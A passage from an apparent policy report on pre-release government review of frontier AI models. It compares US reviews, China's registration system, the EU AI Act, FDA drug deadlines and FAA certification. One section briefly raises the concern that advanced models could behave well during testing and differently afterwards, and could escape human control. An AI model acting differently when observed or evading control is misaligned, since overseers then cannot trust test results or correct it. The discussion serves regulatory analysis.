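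Leading the Future's spending favours faster releases, while Anthropic's favours rules that could slow releases, including its own. But the money goes into races for Congress and state offices, and the winners don't decide when a particular model comes out, so any effect is more likely to appear in future laws. OpenAI faced a 13-day delay despite Brockman's donations, which suggests that donations don't buy quick approval. The government also restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic within two weeks of each other, although the two companies' money supported opposing sides.

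Ownership could be a more direct problem. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that the president's family has invested in a developer whose rival is waiting for approval, but it names no such investment. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed that the government itself take equity in AI companies, a proposal Sacks called a "stupidity tax", according to Fortune. A government with shares in one developer would gain by approving its models quickly and its rivals' slowly. Equal shares in every developer would remove the reason for favouritism but give officials a reason to approve everything quickly.

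### Staff who move between laboratories and government

It is hard to predict whether a past job at a laboratory would make a CAISI tester more lenient or stricter. The tester might trust old colleagues too much, or know which of their claims to doubt. A tester who hopes to return to a laboratory might avoid offending one, or try to impress it by finding faults that others missed.

There is no public evidence that a tester's former job changed a CAISI finding, and a biased finding could do only limited harm because CAISI has no veto. The only documented effect of a CAISI official's former job is the removal of its director, Collin Burns, just as the unit's workload was growing.

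People also leave government to influence it from outside. A former counsel to Vice President JD Vance wrote BGR's client analysis of the June order, and Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, publicly leads Innovation Council Action. They can't approve a model, but they know who can, and that knowledge is most valuable when the approval procedure is secret.

### Remedies and their cost in time

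People who defend officials with industry ties usually argue that nobody else knows enough to do the job. This is convincing for CAISI's testers but less so for a policy adviser like Sacks. His experience as an investor may well have been useful, but he would still have had it after selling his shares. The real drawback of strict rules is that some candidates will refuse the job, as Sacks might have done if he had been required to leave Craft.

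Selling the investments that cause the conflict, known as divestment, is the best remedy for financial interests because the official can then work on everything. Stakes in small private companies are harder to sell because they may have few buyers. A reasonable compromise would be to require officials to sell any stake in a frontier developer or in a company likely to be a trusted partner.

Recusal, meaning that an official stays out of particular decisions, works well for narrow interests but poorly for broad ones. Michael, for example, wrote the case against Anthropic and now helps lead the president's AI task force, but he could stay out of decisions about the company's models. The White House said Sacks was recused from matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting investments or got a waiver. Because he had 449 AI-related holdings and no waiver, he would have had to stay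 out of most of the decisions his job involved.

Recusal also reduces the number of available reviewers, who are already scarce. Suppose a team is busy 60% of the time and a review takes 10 days on average. By the queue formula given earlier, an answer takes 25 days on average. If recusals remove a fifth of the team's capacity, the average review takes 12.5 days, the team is busy 75% of the time, and an answer takes 50 days on average.

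A cooling-off period that stops new recruits from reviewing a former employer's models also reduces the time available for reviews. If a developer launches a major model every 69 days, as OpenAI did last summer, a one-year ban would keep a recruit from reviewing about five launches. A ban on joining a laboratory after leaving the government would not reduce reviewing time, but it would make recruitment harder for an agency that already pays less than the companies do.

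Divestment and recusal don't help much with the Pentagon, because an agency can't give up its need for intelligence or recuse itself from its own mission. Congress or the president could instead have the NSA advise on a model's hacking ability and let an agency that doesn't need the model for its own operations make the decision. This would add a step to the review, but the NSA would have less opportunity to prolong it for its own benefit.

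The Center for American Progress also wants developers to be able to go to court whenever the government restricts a model. Anthropic's lawsuits suggest that ordinary court procedure would be too slow. Judge Lin issued her first order 23 days after Hegseth's determination, and the appeals court in Washington took 206 days to reach its main ruling. Fable, by comparison, was offline for 18 days. A right of appeal would help a developer with a finished model only if a judge could rule within days.

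Publishing the reasons for decisions would add the least delay. After each launch, officials could release a short notice stating when they received the model, when they responded, the reasons for any delay, and the interests of everyone who took part. They could leave out the classified test results. After perhaps a dozen launches, outsiders could check whether companies that had quarrelled with the Pentagon waited longer than companies that supplied it.

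## China's registration before launch and the European Union's rules without approval

Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to go through a government review before offering certain generative AI services to the public. It publishes the name of every service that completes the review, but not how long each one waited. The European Union doesn't require approval before launch. Developers of the largest models must notify officials and manage risks, but they choose their own launch dates.

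### Who must register in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI require registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes ordinary chatbots and image generators, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers.

An early draft of China's rules also covered research, but the final rules apply only to services that the public in mainland China can use, as *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) explains. A hospital or factory can therefore run an unregistered model internally, and a developer can train and test a model without registering it.

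Companies that build an application on someone else's registered model register with a local office and avoid the full national procedure. By 31 October 2026, companies had registered 955 applications this way, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an announcement by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

China's full procedure for generative models amounts to licensing, because a company has to complete it before launch. Officials test the model directly, often several times. The official term is *bei'an*, or "filing", which sounds as if the company only has to inform the government. That is roughly true of China's older register of algorithms, which ChinaTalk describes as largely a formality.

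### What officials test

A company applies to its local cyberspace office, which forwards the application to the national regulator for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Many products need two filings. The company files its algorithm with the national office and its generative AI service with the provincial one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). A single website has handled both kinds of filing since 9 November 2026, according to the regulator's notice.

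The company must first assess its own model against a national standard. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) reports that the standard lists 31 risks, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. The company must also check its training data, including data for later fine-tuning. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out".

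The 2024 version of the standard required a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer, so a developer couldn't pass by building a chatbot that refused every question that touched on politics.

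Officials then ask their own questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, a summary of a July 2024 Financial Times report, officials also examine training data and safety procedures.

The Chinese content tests mostly cover what a model writes, whereas the American reviews of 2026 mostly covered whether a model could break into computers. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass the Chinese tests.

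### How many services have registered, and how long it takes

China's register listed 64 generative AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245.

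Registrations also sped up during 2026. The regulator added 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October. But a faster flow doesn't necessarily mean a shorter wait. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking,

number under review = completions per month × average months under review.

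If 133 services complete review every two months, an average wait of two months would mean about 133 are under review at any time, and an average wait of four months would mean about 266. The regulator doesn't publish the number under review, so outsiders can't work out the average wait from the register.

The best available figure on filing times comes from Beijing. City officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that the average had fallen from four months to two after they began giving companies one-to-one guidance (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 registered models at the time, about 27% of the national total.

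This is an official claim of success, and it's unclear whether the two months are counted from a company's first contact or from a complete application. Beijing's officials may also be faster than those elsewhere. But the claim fits older accounts. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that testing took months and involved trial and error, and the lawyers interviewed by ChinaTalk found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing. If guidance really halved the time, much of the earlier wait probably went into correcting weak applications.

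If a developer applies with 20 days of work left, a two-month review delays release by about 40 days and a four-month review by about 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by comparison, reached the public 13 days late.

Companies don't seem to repeat the full procedure for every update. In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change to only one existing entry, though Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. The wait probably affects mainly new companies and new kinds of product. Apple's AI features, for instance, first reached American iPhones in October 2024. Their Chinese registration was extended to tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so registration can't explain the whole two-year delay.

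### Did registration slow Chinese developers?

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argues that registration alone shows how strict central regulation can slow innovation. It cites the fact that companies had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, about 70 of them large language models. The argument is weak because nobody knows how many models companies would have launched without the rule, and the number registered has since grown greatly.

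Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot is a better example of an early delay. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) recounts that Baidu presented it in March 2023, but the general public could use it only around the start of September, after the government had approved it. Most of those months passed before the Interim Measures took effect in mid-August, so Baidu seems to have waited longer for the government to write the rules than for officials to apply them.

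Chinese developers have also had too few advanced chips, largely because of American export controls. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls computing power a "real constraint" on them, though one they have partly worked around. A chip shortage slows training and limits how many people can use a model, in China or elsewhere. Registration, by contrast, mainly affects when the Chinese public gets a service.

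Until October 2026, publishing a model's weights did not require this kind of review, unlike offering a public chatbot. If Chinese open-weight models score below the best American ones at release, the wait for chatbot registration can't be the direct cause, and chips are a much more plausible explanation.

Registration could still have indirect effects. Engineers who filter training data and compile banks of forbidden questions have less time for other work. Because filtering happens before training, it can also change the published weights. If registration delays a company's revenue, the company may have less to spend on its next model. No available evidence measures these effects.

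One way to estimate the delay is to compare the day a developer publishes a model's weights with the day it offers the model to the Chinese public. DeepSeek did both on the same day with its R1 model in January 2025. It might have held back the weights until the service was ready, but it had little reason to. The added delay may therefore be close to zero for an established developer updating an existing chatbot.

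Some companies may launch without registering. In the first phase of a campaign in 2026, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the July newsletter of Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm. That is over 11 times the number of services on the national register in October, although many of the products may have broken rules on content rather than registration.

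On balance, registration has probably cost new entrants between one and four months each, and has done little to slow the leading laboratories.

### Tighter control over advanced models in 2026

In 2026 Beijing's attention turned from what chatbots tell Chinese users to who abroad can use Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, and links these talks to concern about American models such as Mythos. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that month that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights.

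On 16 October, China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, and the public could comment until 15 November. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires a company to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or passes it to a foreign owner. The company must state who will receive the technology and for what purpose. This requirement applied immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect.

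A ministry spokesperson explained the draft to Xinhua, the state news agency:

- China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code.
- Exporters of AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence.
- Developers that publish a model openly would get an automatic licence, almost as soon as they applied.
- Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.
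- Offering a restricted model to foreigners through an app or website would not count as an export.

The last rule is nearly the opposite of the American export controls on Fable in June, which covered foreigners' use of the model over the internet.

So far the new step has been quick. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. But developers used to publish weights without this step, and officials who can issue a licence automatically can presumably also stop doing so, which could delay releases for longer.

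A general AI law could change the system again. It has been on the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found in October that China had still not enacted it. The country's economic planning agency promised in July to speed up work on the law, according to Merits & Tree.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

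More duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by attacking its safeguards.

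A developer can notify the Commission in the middle of training, months before a launch, and doesn't have to wait for an answer. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to send the Commission a report on each such model's risks by the day they launch it. In some cases they can send the full report up to 15 working days late if they submit an interim version first.

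The European system therefore has no R in the formula for added delay. A developer loses time only if its testing and paperwork take longer than the rest of its launch preparations. The system is closer to the disclosure laws of California and New York than to Chinese registration, although the EU has stronger powers after launch.

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

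The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but not its duties for general-purpose models. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Some of these products need an outside body's certificate before sale, which may be why people sometimes describe the whole Act as an approval system.

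### Products that reached Europe late

Several American companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. The delays in the table run from the first broad launch outside the EU, or from the American launch, to the first launch in the EU.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | EU launch | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 days | Data protection |
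| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days | Data protection |
| Llama 3.2 image-reading models | 25 September 2024 | Withheld | No end date | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | None named |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | 15 September 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 88 days | Competition |

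Google had planned to open its chatbot, Bard, to Europeans in mid-June 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, objected that it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Bard arrived about four weeks after the planned date, so the objection accounts for less than half of the 64 days.

It is harder to tell how much of Meta's delay the same regulator caused. In June 2024 the regulator asked Meta to stop its plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta replied that without this data it could offer only a second-rate assistant, and postponed the launch. It launched the assistant 279 days later with a model it had not trained on European users' data. That suggests Meta could have launched earlier if it had accepted a less tailored product.

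Meta also withheld Llama models that could read images. Their licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although people elsewhere could download them freely. Meta complained publicly of an unpredictable regulatory environment, but the problem it described was using European data for training under data-protection law.

Data-protection regulators can also cause a product to be withdrawn. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The block lasted longer than Fable's 18 days offline.

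Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. The company argued that opening its new features to rivals could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, saw the decision as an admission that Apple was using the features to shut out competitors.

Some evidence suggests that the law mattered. From October 2024, people in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac, which this part of the competition law didn't cover, but not on an iPhone, which it did. Language was also a reason to wait. The first version worked only in American English, so many Europeans would have had little use for it, and Apple brought the iPhone version to the EU in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

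None of these companies blamed the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Five of the six products launched elsewhere before those duties applied, and all six did so before the Commission could enforce them. The table therefore provides very little evidence of how the AI Act will affect launches, though it provides a good deal about the effects of privacy and competition law.

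## Drug approval: deadlines, company fees and late safety problems

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. People who want the government to license AI models often cite this system as an example. It is also a good case for studying delay, because researchers can compare the FDA's decisions before and after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews and the agency accepted deadlines in return.

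### Years of trials, months of review

Most of the wait for a new drug comes from testing. A company tests the drug on animals, then checks it for toxicity in people, usually healthy volunteers, and then tests whether it is safe and effective in patients. The human trials typically last five to ten years (Cohen, Gurun and Li, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2020), and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never win approval.

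The company submits its application only after the trials, and it can run to 100,000 pages. Cohen, Gurun and Li cite estimates that the FDA receives 100 to 150 applications a year and approves about 60%. Its reviewers also decide which doses the company may sell, for which illnesses, and with what warnings. A rushed review can therefore do harm even when the drug deserves approval, for instance if the reviewers overlook a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

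Since 1997 the FDA has had 10 months to review a standard drug and 6 months to review a priority drug, which is one that treats an illness with no satisfactory treatment or greatly improves on existing treatments. It aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. A refusal also counts as a decision, so the agency can meet its deadline even when it sends the company back to do more work.

By the time a company applies, it has finished its main trials and has little left to do before launch, so nearly all of the review time delays the release. But the system's largest cost is the experiments that the regulator requires before the application, as Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A government that copied the review for AI models without the trials would avoid most of that cost, but its officials would have much less evidence to judge.

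### Faster reviews after 1992

Reviews became much shorter and more predictable after the fee law. The table uses figures from *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022.

| Period | Median review time | Spread of the middle half of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1992 law | 26.6 months | 23.6 months |
| 1992 to 2012 | 12.9 months | 14.9 months |
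| 2012 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 4.1 months |

The narrower spread in review times may have helped companies nearly as much as the shorter median. A company that expects a decision within a few months of a known date can book factory time and train its sales staff, which it can hardly do if the decision might come a year earlier or later.

The share of new drugs that reached the American market first also rose, from 2–3% in the 1980s to 60% by 1998, according to the review *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, written for emergency physicians. Faster approval was probably not the only reason, but it must have helped.

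The money and the deadlines arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and three colleagues concluded in the journal Health Affairs that the number of reviewers mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them. If they were right, Congress could have achieved much of the same speed by paying for more reviewers with taxes, and the FDA would have depended less on the companies it regulates.

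### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covers 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimates the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still waiting for a decision. After the 1992 law, the rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level.

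Standard drugs provide even better evidence. Their approvals peaked in the twelfth month of review when the deadline was 12 months, and the peak moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to 10. Before 1992 there was no peak in either month. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would have moved the peak this way.

The FDA had a strong reason to finish reviews on time, since it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. But once a review was late, it could no longer count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry. A deadline can therefore speed up reviews that are nearly due at the expense of those already overdue.

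The claim that the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons or had to add a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

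The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. Those 88 drugs were only 28% of the total, so Carpenter and the FDA were evidently counting approvals differently.

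The correction reduced the gap but did not close it. At the lower rate, the 88 drugs would have had four or five severe problems between 1993 and 2005, but they had about 13. The result therefore depends on only eight or nine drugs, which is why a handful of missing warnings mattered so much.

The 2011 article covered more years and more measures of harm. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, how new the treatment was and how many drugs the company had already brought to market. They suspect that deadlines most disrupt the last stages of a review, when officials should be discussing warnings and deciding how to explain the risks to doctors.

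In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question and found no robust or statistically significant link. They argued that the earlier article left out obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, though Carpenter also had an earlier finding to defend.

An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, and they would have caused more safety problems anyway. This is plausible, but the comparison group also included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest to review.

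Cohen, Gurun and Li looked for the same behaviour where no official deadline could explain it. December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals between 1980 and 2016, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. In their sample from Europe and Asia, it accounted for 21%. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so officials had no annual quota to fill in December. Approvals also surged at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. The most likely explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

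Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they call this a rough calculation, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, slightly less careful reviews in December might do more good than harm.

Officials under pressure approve drugs instead of refusing them, even though they can expect more blame for a harmful approval. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because the number of approvals is visible immediately, while side effects may take years to emerge. The FDA also cites its approvals when it asks Congress for money. An official's caution can therefore depend on which mistake people will notice first.

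Strong evidence shows that deadlines change the timing of decisions, but the evidence that they make decisions worse is only suggestive, and the size of the harm is uncertain. These findings don't justify removing deadlines, because patients died waiting for drugs before 1992, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Company money and company influence

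Company fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees on these reviews, and fees and public money together supported 5,153 full-time positions, according to the agency's *FY 2025 PDUFA Financial Report*. Companies therefore paid for more than half of the work, unless the average position cost more than about $528,000.

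The industry's lobby group, BIO (2026), says that the fees don't change any safety standard and that they add to public funding rather than replace it. The claim about funding is doubtful over the long run. The review for emergency physicians argues that fees reduce Congress's incentive to fund the agency, and an agency that has hired thousands of people with company money can't easily do without that money.

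The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA is already negotiating terms for the next five years with companies, patient groups and others. These negotiations give the industry as a whole a say in the targets that its own regulator must meet, which is a conflict of interest for the FDA as an institution. An individual company still can't buy an approval with its fee, because it pays before the decision and gets no refund if the FDA refuses.

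It is less clear whether large or experienced companies get faster decisions. They do have some advantages. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. This is a serious expense for a start-up but not for a large company, although small companies can get a waiver for their first application. Experienced companies also know what reviewers want to see. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company with a good reputation at the agency can expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait.

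This doesn't have to be favouritism, because it makes sense for a reviewer to spend less time checking a company's data if they have been reliable for twenty years. But a small company with an equally good drug would still wait longer, and the effect on competition would be the same as if the agency were biased. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the 50 largest firms when they measured the effect of deadlines, but that adjustment doesn't explain why one firm waits longer than another.

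Many reviewers also leave for the industry. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the BMJ that 26 of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA had left the agency, and that 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for drug companies. This does not show that the reviewers had been lenient while at the FDA. A company might hire a former reviewer to reward leniency, or because nobody else understands the rules so well.

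### Vouchers, vacancies and politics

In June 2025 the FDA announced "national priority vouchers", which its then commissioner, Marty Makary, would award to certain drugs. The agency would try to review these drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Companies could submit their applications in parts and talk to reviewers more often. A council would discuss each drug with senior leaders, but the usual FDA centre would still make the final decision.

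By November 2026, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The 12 included a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. Reviews can evidently go much faster when senior officials want them to. It is too early to know whether these drugs will have more safety problems, and 12 may be too few to ever tell.

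Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the short timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

More seriously, critics suspected that the administration was using the vouchers to favour companies that met President Trump's demands, such as offering lower prices. Affordability was one of the five national priorities that could qualify a drug for a voucher. Lower prices are a legitimate aim, but they don't affect how long it takes to check whether a drug is safe.

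A company might also concede a lot to get a voucher, because a drug with annual sales of $1.5 billion would bring in about $1 billion in eight months. Officials who can offer faster review in exchange for concessions have a reason to keep the normal review slow, because companies wouldn't bargain for a voucher if the normal review took two months.

The faster track depended heavily on Makary. He left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denied this and said it was reviewing feedback from a public hearing in June. McGovern cites one source who claims that the FDA is leaving voucher applications open but not acting on them. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. Companies that had planned a launch around a two-month review are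 again unsure when a decision will come. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that, even before this, industry groups had asked how the pilot worked and what would follow it.

The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Trump nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August, but the Senate has not yet confirmed her.

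Some decisions have been late. In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that it would miss the deadline for a drug against hereditary swelling attacks because of a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug a few weeks later. It also missed its 1 April 2025 deadline for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, after a senior official had reportedly stepped in, and approved the vaccine about six weeks late. More reviewers would have helped KalVista but probably not Novavax. Two cases can't establish how often the agency now misses its deadlines, but they show that it can miss them even when companies pay fees to support timely reviews.

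### Which conditions frontier models meet

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies test more carefully because the regulator can refuse them, and their test results let it refuse on good grounds. The American reviews of 2026 included some of this testing but, at least on paper, gave officials no power to refuse.

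The system works for drugs because several conditions hold. The table lists the main ones from their article, with an assessment of how far frontier models meet them in late 2026.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Weak, because developers keep changing models and adding tools |
| Companies that officials can identify | Yes | Mostly, for the strongest models |
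| Tests that measure the danger | Large trials, for harms that doctors already recognise | Partly for hacking, poorly for dangers nobody has seen before |
| Testing that officials can observe | Companies must register drugs before human trials | Only as far as developers cooperate |
| An enforceable ban on early release | Mostly, with help from doctors and insurers | Good for American models on the developer's own computers, poor for foreign and open-weight ones |

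A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI model can change. Further training can alter its abilities, as can software that lets it browse the web or run programs. Reviewers would never catch up if every change needed approval, but if no changes did, a developer could get a weak model approved and improve it afterwards. China seems to deal with this by letting most updates through without a new registration, which is reasonable when regulating what a chatbot says about politics but riskier when regulating its ability to hack.

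The tests are a harder problem. Drug trials rely on large numbers of patients. If each patient has probability p of a side effect, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

If a model likewise gives 3,000 safe answers in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only for requests like those in the test. Attackers, unlike patients, deliberately look for ways to cause a failure. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that advanced models, unlike molecules, might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

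They worry most about harms that nobody has imagined. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to look for it, but there is no comparable record for an AI system that escapes human control. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

Hacking is now a partial exception, because testers can count the flaws a model finds and check whether its attacks work, and there have been real incidents to learn from. Approval based on hacking ability therefore looks more feasible than it did when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, though approval based on the risk of losing control of a model would still depend largely on judgement.

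A rule about release might also come too late. A failed drug hurts no one on the shelf, but thieves could steal an unreleased model, or it could do damage while the developer's staff were using it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that host them. This would protect against more dangers, but developers would have to wait for the government's review much earlier, when a delay could hold up research as well as sales.

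Enforcement is easier in some ways than it was for the early FDA. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out could notice. The Commerce Department also got Fable 5 offline within hours. But if American developers had to wait for approval and Chinese open-weight developers didn't, customers could switch to the Chinese models.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* concluded that the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet but could develop. Drug regulation itself began in 1906 with a power to remove products from sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof that a drug works only in 1962. The paper leaves open whether such a system is desirable for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, but also wants governments to prepare extensively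 first.

An alternative is to release a model early and require more tests afterwards, but a company has less to gain from finishing the tests once its product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

The FDA's timetable would be too slow for AI. A standard drug review takes 10 months, more than four times as long as OpenAI took to follow GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra. An AI review would have to take weeks, like the 30-day window in the June executive order, but officials lose nothing under that order if they take longer. If Congress penalized them for missing the deadline, experience with drugs suggests that they would make many decisions around day 30 and rush some of the checks.

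Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would review some of the drugs they approved during a rush a second time before giving final approval. For AI, the second review could come after release, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. The developer could restrict such a model within hours if officials found a problem, whereas a drug company has to recall its pills from pharmacies and patients' homes.

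## Aircraft certification: inspections delegated to the manufacturer

An American manufacturer can't deliver a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. Unlike the FDA, whose staff judge the results of drug companies' trials, the FAA lets the manufacturer's own engineers decide whether most parts of the design meet its rules. At Boeing, this arrangement helped a dangerous design win approval on time, and the company's next aircraft then took years longer to approve.

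### Who checks the design

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* outlines the process. The agency and the manufacturer first define the project and the standards that apply. The manufacturer proposes how to show that the design meets them, through tests, analyses, inspections or simulations, and the FAA verifies the result. For a new version of an existing aircraft, a manufacturer can seek an amended type certificate, which lets the FAA concentrate on what has changed. Boeing used this route for every version of the 737 MAX, starting from a certificate that dates from the 1960s.

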